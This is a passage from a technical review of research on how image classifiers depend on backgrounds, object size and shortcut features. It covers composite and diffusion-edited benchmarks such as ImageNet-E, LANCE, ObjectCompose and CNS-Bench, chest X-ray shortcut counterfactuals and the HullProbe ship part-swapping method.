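Here u_i is the row for category i, so the distance is 0 when two rows point in the same direction. Bersch and colleagues computed it for ten ImageNet classifiers, put the ten sets of distances on a common scale, and averaged them:

D(i, j) = (1/10) × Σ_m [D_m(i, j) − mean_m] / sd_m

where mean_m and sd_m are the mean and standard deviation of classifier m's distances. A final step rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. The nearest neighbours of "hen" are other birds, and those of "holster" are weapons.

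Each background is assigned the category of the object it originally contained. If a background once held a jacamar, a tropical bird, its distance from a pasted object is the distance between "jacamar" and that object's category. The scale therefore compares two objects rather than an object and a scene. A monkey may be as likely as another bird to live in a jacamar's forest, but the scale can still place it much further away.

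For the main experiment, Bersch and colleagues chose 260 backgrounds and pasted up to four objects of every category onto each at random positions, producing 953,862 composites. They ranked the categories by their distance from each background and compared accuracy on the nearest 25 ranks with accuracy on the farthest 25. All 35 models were less accurate on the farthest ranks, by 9 to 19 points and by 14.5 on average. Accuracy fell gradually as distance increased.

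Differences between the cut-outs explain part of the decline. When Bersch and colleagues adjusted for position, size, background and the difficulty of each cut-out, the average decline fell to 9.9 points. When they also adjusted for brightness and colour differences at the object's edge, on a separate sample of 30,000 composites, the trend barely changed. The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the effect of distance itself, although it may still combine the effect of an unlikely scene with that of a scene that doesn't match the cut-out's lighting or viewpoint.

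The curve starts from composites, so it excludes any effect that pasting has on all of them equally. It also differs from the 12 to 16 points lost on plain or noisy backgrounds, which remove helpful context without adding misleading context. The 13.3% accuracy from backgrounds alone understates how much those backgrounds reveal. Across all 35 models, about a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 categories nearest to the missing object, compared with 2.9% when Bersch and colleagues shuffled the labels. A background may therefore suggest a water bird even when it doesn't identify the species.

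Accuracy fell with distance on average across backgrounds, but it tended to rise on 76 of the 260, and strongly on 25 of those. Bersch and colleagues call this facilitation, though a rising curve shows only that distant objects did better than near ones on that background. It doesn't show that either did better than on a blank background. Natural scenes mostly produced falling curves, while human-made scenes more often produced rising ones. Bersch and colleagues suggest that a room or a street can plausibly contain a wider range of things than a coral reef, but they have not tested this.

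### Objects that the patches identify but the answer does not

Some of the errors occur even though the network has apparently detected the object. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer that divides each picture into 196 patches. It gathers information from the patches into an additional list of numbers, called the class token, and its last layer computes the answer from that list. Bersch and colleagues applied the last layer to each patch separately to see which category the patch would give by itself.

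They called a picture "found-but-lost" if the network classified it wrongly even though at least 20 patches gave the object's exact category. Such pictures made up 14.1% of 75,000 composites, or about a third of all errors. The correct category was among the top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. In the last layers, the patches moved further towards the object's category while the class token moved away from it.

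To test whether the correct answer could be recovered, Bersch and colleagues replaced the top answer with the runner-up when the two logits were close, the runner-up's patches formed a tighter cluster, and the two categories were far apart. The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 others, but made 456 correct answers wrong. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points, which is probably too optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same pictures. With the same thresholds, four other transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points.

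These cases don't explain most of the decline with distance, because their share changed only modestly. The main increase was in errors where few patches gave the object's category. By the last layers, the patches have exchanged so much information that many of those that give the object's category contain only background. The pasted object covers about a tenth of the picture, or roughly 20 patches, but in the clearest correct cases an average of 142 patches gave its category.

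### Does the distance predict its own result?

One objection is that the distance is derived from classifiers and then used to predict classifiers' errors. If "seal" and "sea lion" have similar weights, anything in a seal's background that supports "seal" will probably support "sea lion" too. This alone might produce some decline with distance.

Bersch and colleagues first checked whether the decline was steeper for the models that had supplied the weights. The eight suppliers, out of 35 models, declined by 15.4 points on average, compared with 17.2 for six related models and 13.3 for 21 models from unrelated families. Seven of the suppliers also declined about as much on a scale from their own weights (11.4 points) as on scales from the others' weights (11.1). The eighth, ResNet-101, lost 24.3 points on its own scale, but the other models also declined steeply on that scale.

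They then built new scales from other sources. Three used networks that had learned from images without labels (DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE), to which the researchers added a last layer trained on ImageNet's labels. Others used the similarity of the images themselves, the similarity of the category names according to CLIP's text encoder, or the number of steps between categories in WordNet. The composites and the models' answers stayed the same, and only the ranking changed:

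| Source of the distance | Accuracy at the farthest ranks compared with the nearest |
|---|---|
| Weights of ten classifiers | 14.5 points lower |
| DINOv1 with a trained last layer | 8.1 points lower |
| DINOv2 with a trained last layer | 10.2 points lower |
| MAE with a trained last layer | 12.5 points lower |
| DINOv2, similarity of the best-matching images | 2.2 points higher |
| DINOv2, similarity of the five best matches | 2.1 points higher |
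| CLIP, category names | falls, then ends higher |
| WordNet, steps between categories | falls, then rises |

The controls rule out the simplest form of the objection, that each model's own weights produce its own decline. But every scale that reproduces the decline comes from a layer trained to tell ImageNet's categories apart. The same DINOv2 network gives a decline with a trained layer and none with plain image similarity. The experiments therefore show that accuracy falls as the object's category becomes less similar to the background's original category, by the kind of similarity ImageNet classifiers learn. This is narrower than saying that accuracy falls with semantic distance in general. Bersch and colleagues have not tested whether people would rank the categories the same way.

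Liao, Zhang and Chen (2022), in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, order backgrounds without using the weights of the classifier under test. A scene-recognition program lists keywords for each image, such as "sky" and "tree", and the researchers count how often keywords occur together:

confidence(a → b) = share of images with both a and b / share of images with a

These values form a network of keywords. A background is close to a photograph if it shares the photograph's keywords, and further away if the search must follow several links to reach it. This distance comes closer to measuring how likely a scene is for an object, which Liao and colleagues distinguish from how similar two images look. The distance still depends on the scene-recognition program, which may have learned some of the same associations as the classifier.

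### The hardest pairing of objects and backgrounds

Li used classifiers to identify which backgrounds were hard, instead of ranking them in advance, and then tested whether those backgrounds were also hard for other classifiers. The test used eight objects from COCO (car, bus, dog, truck, cat, airplane, horse and train) and eight backgrounds (sky, tree, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds). Li took 100 examples of each and pasted each object example onto one background of each type, making 6,400 composites.

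Forty ImageNet classifiers took part, with accuracies on ImageNet from 63.1% to 88.9%. Li split them into two halves of similar strength. One half measured the effect of each background against plain grey:

effect = accuracy on the background − accuracy on grey

A pairing gives each object a different background, so there are 8! = 40,320 possible pairings. The hardest pairing is the one with the lowest total effect. The other half of the classifiers was then used to compare this pairing with 200 random pairings of the same objects and backgrounds.

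Li's compositing check pastes each object back onto its own surroundings and excludes a classifier if its number of correct answers out of 800 changes by more than 8. Of the 20 test classifiers, 18 passed on the original photographs and 14 on a new set. Four of the six that failed on the new set had become more accurate after pasting. Because the check counts only the net change, MobileNetV3-Small passed on the new photographs even though pasting made 8 correct answers wrong and 7 wrong answers correct.

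The check also can't detect effects from seams that are visible only on a new background, so Li separately tried blurring the edge of the mask or trimming it by one pixel. Neither changed the result much.

On the photographs used to choose the pairing, accuracy fell from 49.8% with random pairings to 42.4% with the hardest one. This drop is weak evidence, since the hardest of 40,320 pairings will be hardest partly by chance. After Li allowed for the search, the lower bound on the drop was 1.3 points, below the preset minimum of 3 points. The new photographs gave a fairer test because the pairing was already fixed. The 14 classifiers' accuracy on these fell from 50.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 6.6 points with a lower bound of 4.2. A third set of photographs gave a similar drop.

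Two combinations, airplanes against buildings and trucks against the sea, accounted for about 70% of the drop. On the new photographs, accuracy was 22.9 points lower for the airplanes and 13.9 points lower for the trucks than with random pairings. Without those two objects and two backgrounds, the drop was 3.0 points with a lower bound of 0.6, too low to meet Li's criterion. Accuracy on cars was slightly higher against clouds, their background in the hardest pairing, than against random backgrounds. It was lowest against the concrete wall, but in the hardest pairing that background was paired with the bus.

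The comparison with grey is close to the test for a fault described above. In the half used to choose the pairing, accuracy on airplanes was 51 points lower against buildings than against grey, so the classifier could often recognize an airplane from its pixels alone but failed when a building was behind it. None of the 64 combinations, including an airplane in the sky, gave reliably higher accuracy than grey. This fits the finding that context helps little when the object is large, since Li's objects spanned 134 of the picture's 224 pixels.

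A combination's rarity does not explain how hard it is to classify. In COCO, 37% of airplane photographs include part of a building, but only 2% of truck photographs include the sea. Grass appears in 31% of the airplane photographs and snow in 1%, yet grass lowered accuracy by 44 points and snow by 30. These counts are crude, because a terminal at the edge of a photograph counts as a building even if the airplane is against the sky. A busy background may also hide the airplane's outline, which would make the combination hard even without any learned association.

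Li also tried choosing the hardest background for each object, again using each background once. This lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on the original photographs, but the same matching by position lowered it by only 2.8 points on new ones. The pairing by type lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on both sets. Much of the effect of searching picture by picture is therefore specific to those pictures, and what carries over to new ones is mostly the type of background. This is a reason for caution about the worst-case figures from ImageNet-9.

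The hardest pairing did not change which classifiers looked best. On the new photographs, 79 pairs of classifiers had a reliable order across all the combinations, and none of those orders reliably reversed. The weaker classifiers lost the most, so the test mainly adds information about how much each classifier loses.

### A continuous scale of generated changes

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, use a diffusion model to make changes of any strength. They train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, to capture the difference between a category and the same category under some condition, such as "in heavy snow". A number s then controls how strongly the adapter acts:

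weights used = original weights + s × adapter weights

At s = 0 the model generates an ordinary picture, and larger values add more snow. The adapter acts only during the last 75% of the denoising steps, so the layout stays roughly the same. The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet categories and 14 conditions, each at five strengths. Six conditions are weather and eight are styles such as cartoon or painting.

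For each picture, the failure point is the smallest s at which the classifier's answer becomes wrong:

failure point = min { s : f(x_s) ≠ y }

Failures built up gradually with snow, but many occurred around s = 1.5 with the cartoon style, perhaps because classifiers began to predict "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet category. The ranking of classifiers could also depend on the strength. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer did better than the others at low strength and worse at high strength, so a test at a single strength would have found only one of these rankings.

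A strong adapter can change a picture so much that it no longer shows the object, and a classifier that correctly rejects the original category is then marked wrong. Dünkel and colleagues therefore filter the pictures by their similarity to the category's description and to the unchanged picture. On pictures that people had labelled, the filter removed 88% of those that no longer showed the category and 12% of those that still did. A filter based only on CLIP's match between picture and description removed 36% of the pictures that still showed the category. Many of these were hard to classify, so removing them made the classifiers look more robust than they were.

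Unlike the ratio of context to object, s does not isolate the context. Heavy snow covers the animal as well as the field, and a cartoon style redraws both. As with the erupting volcano, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the object or the context was responsible.

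## Rewriting backgrounds with diffusion models

Composites leave a seam around the object, and the generated styles of *CNS-Bench* redraw the object itself. Combining a diffusion model with a mask reduces both problems, because the model draws a new background to fit the object and the mask restricts the changes to that background.

### How a masked edit works

*ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the procedure below on ImageNet photographs. The procedure needs a photograph x and a mask m, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere.

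1. Add random noise ε to the photograph: x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε. The number a_t falls from about 1 (hardly any noise) to about 0 (hardly anything else) as the noise level t rises. At a_t = 0.64, the result is 0.8 times the photograph plus 0.6 times the noise.
2. Have the diffusion model remove a little noise from the whole picture, steered by a condition such as a written description. Call the result b.
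3. Take a fresh copy of the original photograph and add about as much noise as b still contains. Call this o.
4. Take the object from o and everything else from b: x_(t−1) = m · o + (1 − m) · b.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the noise is gone.

The object keeps almost exactly its original pixels. Because the object was present at every step, the model could fit the colours and edges of the background to it, which a single paste at the end would not allow. Li and colleagues measured the benefit on pictures with resized objects using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the image features of two sets of pictures and is lower when the sets are more alike. Simple pasting gave an FID of 50.6 and blending gave 32.6.

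The amount of noise in step 1 determines how much of the old background remains. With moderate noise, the model keeps the broad shapes and redraws only the detail. Starting from pure noise produces a new scene. Either way, the object keeps its original lighting and viewpoint, as in a composite.

### Small changes in ImageNet-E

ImageNet-E steers the background with a complexity score instead of a description. The score treats the picture as a sum of light and dark waves and adds up their strengths:

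complexity = Σ |F(x)|

Here F is the Fourier transform, which finds those waves. The score needs a clean picture, so at each step the program estimates one from the noisy picture and the model's noise prediction ε̂:

x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε̂) / √a_t

The program then adjusts the background to raise or lower its score. Another version adjusts the background to increase a classifier's error instead. To change the object's size, position or direction, the program removes the object by inpainting, transforms it, and blends it back in.

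Li and colleagues applied eleven edits to 4,352 photographs from 373 animal categories. They report that busier backgrounds cost 9.23 points of top-1 accuracy on average. The 14 networks in their main comparison other than CLIP average slightly less, 8.5 points, and their results for the other edits average out as follows:

| Edit | Average loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Noise added and removed without steering (control) | 1.3 |
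| Simpler background | 5.9 |
| Busier background | 8.5 |
| Background from another photograph | 11.2 |
| Background steered to raise a classifier's error | 26.4 |
| Object enlarged as far as it fits | 1.8 |
| Object shrunk to 10% of the picture | 5.3 |
| Object shrunk to 5% of the picture | 17.3 |
| Object shrunk to 5% and moved | 21.4 |
| Object rotated | 17.8 |

The control accounts for only 1.3 of the 8.5 points, which leaves about 7 for the busier background. But complexity can't be the whole explanation, because all 14 networks also lost accuracy when the background became simpler. Li and colleagues had expected objects to stand out better against simple backgrounds. Both edits make the background less like the one in the photograph. Steering may also add artifacts that the unsteered control would not reveal.

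The figure for moved objects includes the effect of shrinking them. Large objects have little room to move, so this edit starts from objects already shrunk to 5% of the picture. Shrinking alone lowers accuracy by 17.3 points, and moving the object lowers it by only about 4 more. Shrinking also gives the background a larger share of the picture, so the drop may not come entirely from the lost detail.

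More accurate networks generally lost less. With busier backgrounds, a ResNet-50 lost 13.4 points and the much stronger ConvNeXt-B lost 4.9. Adversarial training did not help. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 13.6 points on the busier backgrounds and 57 on a leopard-skin pattern, where the ordinary version lost 36. Adversarial training did not close the background gap in the tests on composites either.

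Li and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with randomly replaced backgrounds, which raised its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 77.5% to 79.0%. Xiao and colleagues, however, had found that training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. The difference may be due to how many backgrounds were replaced. Li and colleagues had masks for only 8,781 of the ImageNet training photographs, so nearly all the photographs kept their original backgrounds, and the network could still learn from those backgrounds.

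### Changing one element of a caption

A complexity score can make a meadow busier, but it can't ask for a thunderstorm. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, steer the edit with language. A captioning program describes the photograph, and a language model changes one element of the caption. It can change:

- the subject of the sentence, such as the breed of the dogs pulling a sled
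- the grammatical object, such as a wooden table that becomes a marble one
- the background, including the weather
- an adjective
- the domain, such as a photograph that becomes a painting

A filter rejects captions whose new words are too close in meaning to the label, since such edits might change the correct answer.

The program then edits the photograph to match, without a mask. It first finds noise that the diffusion model turns back into the photograph when given the old caption. It then starts from the same noise and removes it using the new caption. For part of this process, it reuses the attention maps from the run with the old caption, which link words to places in the picture and parts of the picture to each other. Reusing them for longer preserves more of the photograph but leaves less room for a large change, such as a new background. The program therefore tries several settings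 and keeps an image only if it has changed in roughly the same direction as the caption, as measured by CLIP.

Prabhu and colleagues started with 750 photographs in 15 ImageNet categories that networks often recognise from context, such as "dog sled" and "hockey puck". Their program produced 781 edited images. Top-1 accuracy on these was 5.8 points lower for a ResNet-50, 6.4 for a vision transformer, 4.2 for a ConvNeXt and 8.0 for CLIP. As a control, the program reconstructed the photographs from their unchanged captions, and no network's accuracy changed by more than 0.4 points.

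The control shows that finding the noise and removing it again does little damage, but it can't show what an edit changes besides the intended element. The two accuracies were also measured on different mixes of categories, because the program produced many usable edits for some categories, such as "swimming cap", and few for others. This could explain part of the difference between the accuracies.

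Background edits had the largest effect, followed by changes of domain. Prabhu and colleagues measured this as the average absolute change in the probability of the correct label, so increases count as well as decreases. The ranking does not separate the effect of the object from that of its context, because turning a photograph into a painting redraws the object too, and an adjective may describe the object or something beside it. Background edits also sometimes altered regions other than the background, so they scored lowest for carrying out the requested change in a study with 15 human raters.

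Some individual edits are more informative than the ranking. Replacing the huskies in one picture with schnauzers made a ResNet-50 miss the label "dog sled". The dogs are context for the labelled sled, so the network relied on context as specific as their breed. Replacing the whole background would not have revealed this, because it would have removed the dogs and the snow together.

### New backgrounds from text, colour and texture

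*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) kept the written descriptions but brought back the mask. A segmentation program finds the object from its category name, and a captioning program describes the scene. A version of Stable Diffusion trained for inpainting then fills in everything outside the object. This model receives the mask and the original photograph as inputs, whereas ImageNet-E copies the object back at every step.

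The text steers the result through a comparison. At each step the model predicts the noise once with the description and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε̂_without + w · (ε̂_with − ε̂_without)

Malik and colleagues set w to 7.5. A value of 1 would use only the prediction made with the description, and larger values make the image follow the description more closely.

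They chose 5,505 photographs with accurate masks, the ImageNet-B set on which Fathi and colleagues later tested diffusion classifiers. On 1,000 of these, they compared their own backgrounds with those of ImageNet-E and LANCE. The average results for seven ImageNet classifiers were:

| Background | Accuracy | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% | – |
| ObjectCompose, from the category name | 94.7% | 3.0 |
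| ObjectCompose, from a caption of the photograph | 91.1% | 6.6 |
| ObjectCompose, colour | 83.4% | 14.3 |
| ObjectCompose, texture | 81.6% | 16.2 |
| ObjectCompose, adversarial | 21.7% | 76.1 |
| ImageNet-E, busier | 95.2% | 2.5 |
| ImageNet-E, adversarial | 90.2% | 7.5 |
| LANCE | 85.4% | 12.3 |

The caption condition is the closest to a control, since the caption describes much the same scene as the original. Changing the colour lowers accuracy by about 8 points more than the caption does, and changing the texture by about 10. The category name can help the classifier, because a background generated from "a picture of a goldfish" may contain an aquarium or even another goldfish. The accuracy of CLIP models rose from 77.4% to 81.6% with these backgrounds. Malik and colleagues suggest this may also be because Stable Diffusion and CLIP share a text encoder.

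The colour and texture figures each come from the worst of four descriptions, so they overstate the typical effect. On the full set of photographs, the four colour descriptions caused drops of 10 to 13 points. The drops for the texture descriptions ranged from 9 points for plain "textures" to 18 for "distorted textures". The mildest texture description did slightly less harm than any of the colour descriptions, so whether colour or texture does more harm depends on the wording.

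To make the adversarial backgrounds, the program starts from the caption and adjusts the text embedding and the partly denoised image over 30 rounds to increase a ResNet-50's error. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 2.0%. The accuracy of the other six networks, which were not used in the search, fell to between 14% and 32%, so the backgrounds did not just exploit quirks of one network. But the search doesn't limit how strange a background can become, and the result may not be something a person would describe in words. Like the worst-case search on ImageNet-9, it provides little evidence of how common such backgrounds are.

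The drop in accuracy also depends on which photographs are edited. ImageNet-E's busier backgrounds lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 13.4 points on that benchmark's own photographs, but by only 3.1 points on those used by Malik and colleagues. The latter set started from photographs that a group of classifiers usually got right, so it probably had fewer borderline cases that would be misclassified after an edit. Drops from two benchmarks are therefore comparable only if the photographs are the same.

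### Did the caption edits change the object?

Classifiers lost 12.3 points of accuracy on LANCE's edited images, but Malik and colleagues argue that much of this loss comes from damage to the object rather than reliance on the background. They tested this by hiding the background in both versions of each picture. With only the object visible, average accuracy was 84.4% on the original photographs and 71.6% on the LANCE images. This drop of 12.8 points is about the same as the drop on the full pictures.

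This means that the loss on these pictures can't be used to measure reliance on the background. The backgrounds may still have had an effect, because a distorted object may be easier to recognise with some context around it. The reconstruction control in LANCE could not have caught the problem, because the distortion arises when the caption changes.

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model to generate the object as well as the background, then keeps pictures that several classifiers got wrong. The set can expose failures that classifiers share, but accuracy on it is low partly because of this selection. The pictures also have no unedited versions for comparison, so an error can't be traced to the background alone. Malik and colleagues report an FID against ImageNet of 69 for ImageNet-D's background images and 31 to 45 for their own non-adversarial ones.

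### Thirty-three classes on twenty backgrounds

Accuracy doesn't reveal how a new background caused an error, even when an edit changes only the background. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) built the COVAR benchmark to study how backgrounds cause errors in CLIP models. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place every object on 20 backgrounds, from a beach to a kitchen, producing 33,000 images. CLIP ViT-B/16, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, was 23.8 percentage points less accurate on these images than on the originals.

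Three classes lost little or nothing, and three others lost more than 50 points, so a single average for "reliance on the background" describes few of the classes well.

To sort the errors, Agarwal and colleagues group image patches that CLIP represents similarly. They block one group at a time and record how much the image's match with CLIP's answer weakens. If the groups that matter most lie mainly outside the object, they classify the error as background-driven. For errors centred on the object, they use a language model to judge whether the correct and predicted categories look alike, as a chimpanzee and a siamang do.

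On the new backgrounds, 15.6% of CLIP's errors were background-driven, up from 9.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and 43.7% were confusions between similar categories. CLIP got 47.8% of the edited images wrong, so background-driven errors occurred on about 7.5% of all the edited images, too few to account for a loss of 23.8 points.

Most of the loss must therefore have come from errors where CLIP's answer depended mainly on the object. Emu2 may have blurred the details that separate a chimpanzee from a siamang, or the new background may have disrupted how CLIP processed the object without itself supporting the wrong answer. Changing some patches can produce an answer that other patches support, so the 15.6% does not measure how many errors the new backgrounds caused.

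Agarwal and colleagues also changed the object's size, viewpoint and position on each background. Changing the size lowered the same model's accuracy from 52.2% to 25.0% and raised the background-driven share of errors to 33.9%. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy almost as much, to 26.1%, but that share of errors barely changed, at 16.8%. This fits the earlier finding that context matters most for small objects.

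Across 18 models related to CLIP, accuracy on the new backgrounds ranged from 47.9% to 65.2%. Larger models tended to be more accurate, but the background drove no smaller a share of their errors. The paper concludes that smaller image patches consistently reduce background reliance, but its results only partly support this. Among models trained on the DataComp-1B collection, the background drove 14.2% of errors with 16-pixel patches and 23.6% with 32-pixel patches. For OpenAI's two models of the same size, the share was slightly higher with 16-pixel patches (15.6%) than with 32-pixel patches (14.0%).

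### An agent that chooses its own edits

In all these benchmarks, researchers decide in advance what to change. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) presents SAIA, a program in which a language model chooses the changes and runs the experiments. Given a classifier and a category, SAIA proposes a feature that the classifier might rely on, generates or edits images to test the guess, and reads the classifier's scores.

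SAIA checks its conclusions on new images. If it concludes that a classifier recognises teddy bears by educational settings, it generates one set of images with teddy bears in classrooms and another with teddy bears elsewhere. The first set should score clearly higher if the conclusion is right. In one such run, the scores did not separate as expected. Pictures of children playing with the bear scored highest, so SAIA revised its hypothesis from the setting to the child. It usually stopped after two to four rounds.

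To test SAIA's conclusions, Li and colleagues built 130 artificial classifiers with known biases. Each combines an object detector with a second program that checks for an attribute, such as a beach behind a bird, and lowers the score if the attribute is missing. SAIA's descriptions predicted the scores better over successive rounds, and they were more accurate than descriptions from similar agents that did not check their conclusions.

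SAIA had more difficulty with classifiers that relied on two attributes. It identified both in four of five classifiers that required the two together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, but in only one of five where either attribute was enough. Li and colleagues think it stopped after finding one. The same difficulty arose with the hummingbird and its feeder.

In tests on real models, SAIA reported that CLIP recognises teachers by classroom backgrounds and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. These findings are better treated as hypotheses than as measurements, because the checking step generates separate pictures with and without the classroom, so the teacher's clothes, age and pose can also differ. Masking the person in a single photograph and editing only the background would keep those details fixed.

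### Adding or removing one item

Medical images are the clearest example of why some tests need a small edit rather than a new background. In a chest X-ray, replacing everything outside the heart would also replace the patient's lungs and ribs, so it would not show whether a classifier had diagnosed heart disease from a pacemaker.

In 2024, Weng, Pegios and colleagues used a diffusion model to add or remove only the suspected shortcut, in this case a pacemaker (*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*). They trained a separate classifier to detect the pacemaker and used it to steer the denoising towards an image with or without one. The program creates the mask automatically. At each of the later denoising steps, it compares the estimated clean image with the original, marks the areas that differ most, and restores the original everywhere else.

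To test the method, they trained diagnostic networks on data with a known bias. In the most biased set, every patient with an enlarged heart had a pacemaker and no other patient did. In a milder set the shares were 75% and 25%, and in a balanced set they were 50% and 50%. They did the same for chest drains and collapsed lungs, and for ruler marks and malignant skin lesions. They then added the shortcut to test images without it, removed it from those with it, and measured the average absolute change in the predicted probability of disease:

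| Shortcut and diagnosis | Most biased | Milder bias | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Ruler marks, malignant lesion | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The change grew with the bias in all three cases, as expected if the networks had learned the shortcut. The shortcut would not have helped the balanced networks, so their figures roughly show how much the editing alone changes a prediction. For pacemakers this is 0.12, so editing alone would account for most of the 0.15 change under the milder bias.

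The direction of the change distinguishes the balanced network from the mildly biased one more clearly. In the balanced network, editing the pacemaker raised predictions about as often and as much as it lowered them, so the average change was close to zero. Under the milder bias, removing a pacemaker lowered the predicted probability by 0.14 on average, while adding one raised it by only 0.03. In the most biased network, adding a chest drain raised the probability by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by just 0.04. Removal may have had less effect because the editor left traces of the drains, or because the network found other signs of disease in those patients. A test that only removed drains would have missed most of the network's reliance on them.

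Weng and colleagues explain why comparing groups of patients is not enough to identify a shortcut. Their most biased heart network ranked a diseased patient above a healthy one 98% of the time when the test images had the same bias, but only 58% of the time on balanced images. That gap suggests a shortcut, but if X-rays with pacemakers also tended to carry a certain text label, the network might have learned the label instead of the pacemaker. Removing the pacemaker and leaving the label in place distinguishes the two possibilities.

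The test is reliable only to the extent that the editor can remove the pacemaker without changing signs of the disease. A diffusion model that has mostly seen pacemakers in patients with enlarged hearts might shrink the heart when it removes the device, and the diagnosis would then change for a legitimate reason. Weng and colleagues therefore trained their pacemaker detector only on patients with the disease, so that it could not use an enlarged heart to tell images with pacemakers from those without. The mask also helps prevent unintended changes, but some edits still changed more than the intended feature.

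## Editing object parts, texture and shape

A classifier can ignore the background and still rely on the wrong part of the object. *HullProbe* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) measures this by swapping parts between photographs of ships. Ship types differ mostly in the superstructure, meaning everything above the hull. Bulk carriers have deck cranes, tankers have piping and container ships have stacked containers, while their hulls look broadly alike. A classifier that relies on the hull may fail when something hides the superstructure or when the ship gets a new hull.

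### Six cells and 64 combinations

A segmentation network first finds the ship's outline. Another network, trained on 1,014 ships with deck lines marked by an annotator, separates the hull from the superstructure. The program then finds the ship's long axis and divides it into equal forward, middle and aft thirds, which gives six cells. It doesn't detect the bow, so "forward" is the third nearest the left of the picture.

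To swap a cell, the program takes the corresponding cell from another ship, the donor. It stretches the donor's cell to match the original in length, area and position, trims it to the original's outline, and inpaints any gaps. The other cells and the background stay unchanged. Each of the six cells is either kept or swapped, and the classifier labels all 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Each ship has four donors of other types, chosen for similar proportions, and two of its own type, which makes 64 × 6 = 384 pictures per ship.

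An answer counts as right if it is the original ship's type. Let g be the share of other-type donors for which the answer is right under a given combination. Three quantities follow:

influence of cell p = Pr[ swapping p changes whether the answer is right ]

interaction of p and q = average of [ g(neither swapped) − g(p swapped) − g(q swapped) + g(both swapped) ]

hull share = influence of the three hull cells / influence of all six cells

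The influence is an average over donors and over all arrangements of the other five cells. The interaction is an average over all arrangements of the other four.

An invented example with only two cells, hull and superstructure, and one donor shows how these work. Here are three possible classifiers:

| Classifier | Neither swapped | Hull swapped | Superstructure swapped | Both swapped | Hull influence | Superstructure influence | Interaction |
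|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the superstructure | right | right | wrong | wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs either part | right | right | right | wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Needs both parts | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |

The classifier that needs at least one of the ship's own parts still answers correctly when only the hull is swapped, but answers wrongly when the superstructure is swapped too. The hull therefore affects the answer with one of the two superstructures, so its influence is 0.5. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Swapping one part at a time would have shown no reliance on either, as with the hummingbird and its feeder. The hull share is 50% for the last two classifiers, and only the interaction distinguishes them.

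When every cell is swapped, the picture shows the donor's parts inside the original outline, so even an ideal classifier would usually change its answer. Some influence on the answer is therefore unavoidable, and the hull share measures how that influence is divided.

On real ships, the interactions were fairly small. Individual cells accounted for 63% of the variation in g across the 64 combinations, pairs for another 17%, and larger groups for the remaining 20%.

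### Subtracting swaps within a type

A swap can change the answer because of a visible seam or a different coat of paint. Mohammad and Younis therefore use donors of the same type as a control and subtract their effect:

corrected influence = influence with other-type donors − influence with same-type donors

They applied this to 277 ships of 26 types from the MARVEL collection. The classifier was ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network (one that applies small local filters), with 77.6% accuracy.

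| Cell | Other-type donors | Same-type donors | Corrected influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull, forward | 0.137 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| Hull, middle | 0.211 | 0.139 | 0.072 |
| Hull, aft | 0.138 | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| Superstructure, forward | 0.150 | 0.107 | 0.043 |
| Superstructure, middle | 0.284 | 0.177 | 0.107 |
| Superstructure, aft | 0.153 | 0.113 | 0.040 |

The corrected influences add up to 0.165 for the hull cells and 0.190 for the superstructure cells, so the hull accounts for 46% of the total (95% interval 41% to 52%). Correcting for the control reduces the total influence by about two thirds but hardly changes the hull's share, which would be 45% without the correction.

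The subtraction assumes that both kinds of donor leave equally harmful artifacts. To test this, Mohammad and Younis chose donors at random, which gave worse composites. The corrected hull share was 52%, compared with 51% for well-matched donors. This similarity supports the assumption, but the test used only 61 ships and its intervals were more than 20 points wide.

### Testing the method on planted shortcuts

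Nobody knows how much a classifier should rely on the hull in ordinary photographs, so Mohammad and Younis also created a task in which they knew the hull was a shortcut. They trained networks to separate ships into two groups by superstructure, and grafted one of two fixed hulls onto every ship. The hull matched the group 90% of the time in training but only half the time in the test set.

Exchanging the two hulls tended to change more answers in networks with lower worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of ship group and hull the network handled worst. A network that relies on the hull does badly when the hull points to the wrong group. The correlation was −0.94 across 45 results, from three pairs of hulls, five training methods and three runs of each. Under ordinary training, exchanging the hulls changed 56% of answers and worst-group accuracy was 20%. The most effective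 method, DFR, retrains only the network's last layer, on data in which hull and group are unrelated. It reduced the changes to 12% and raised worst-group accuracy to 65%.

The correlation is strong partly because the two measures are similar. If exchanging the hulls changes the answer, the network is probably wrong with one of them. The test also used the uncorrected rate of changed answers, so it doesn't validate the same-type subtraction or the 46% figure.

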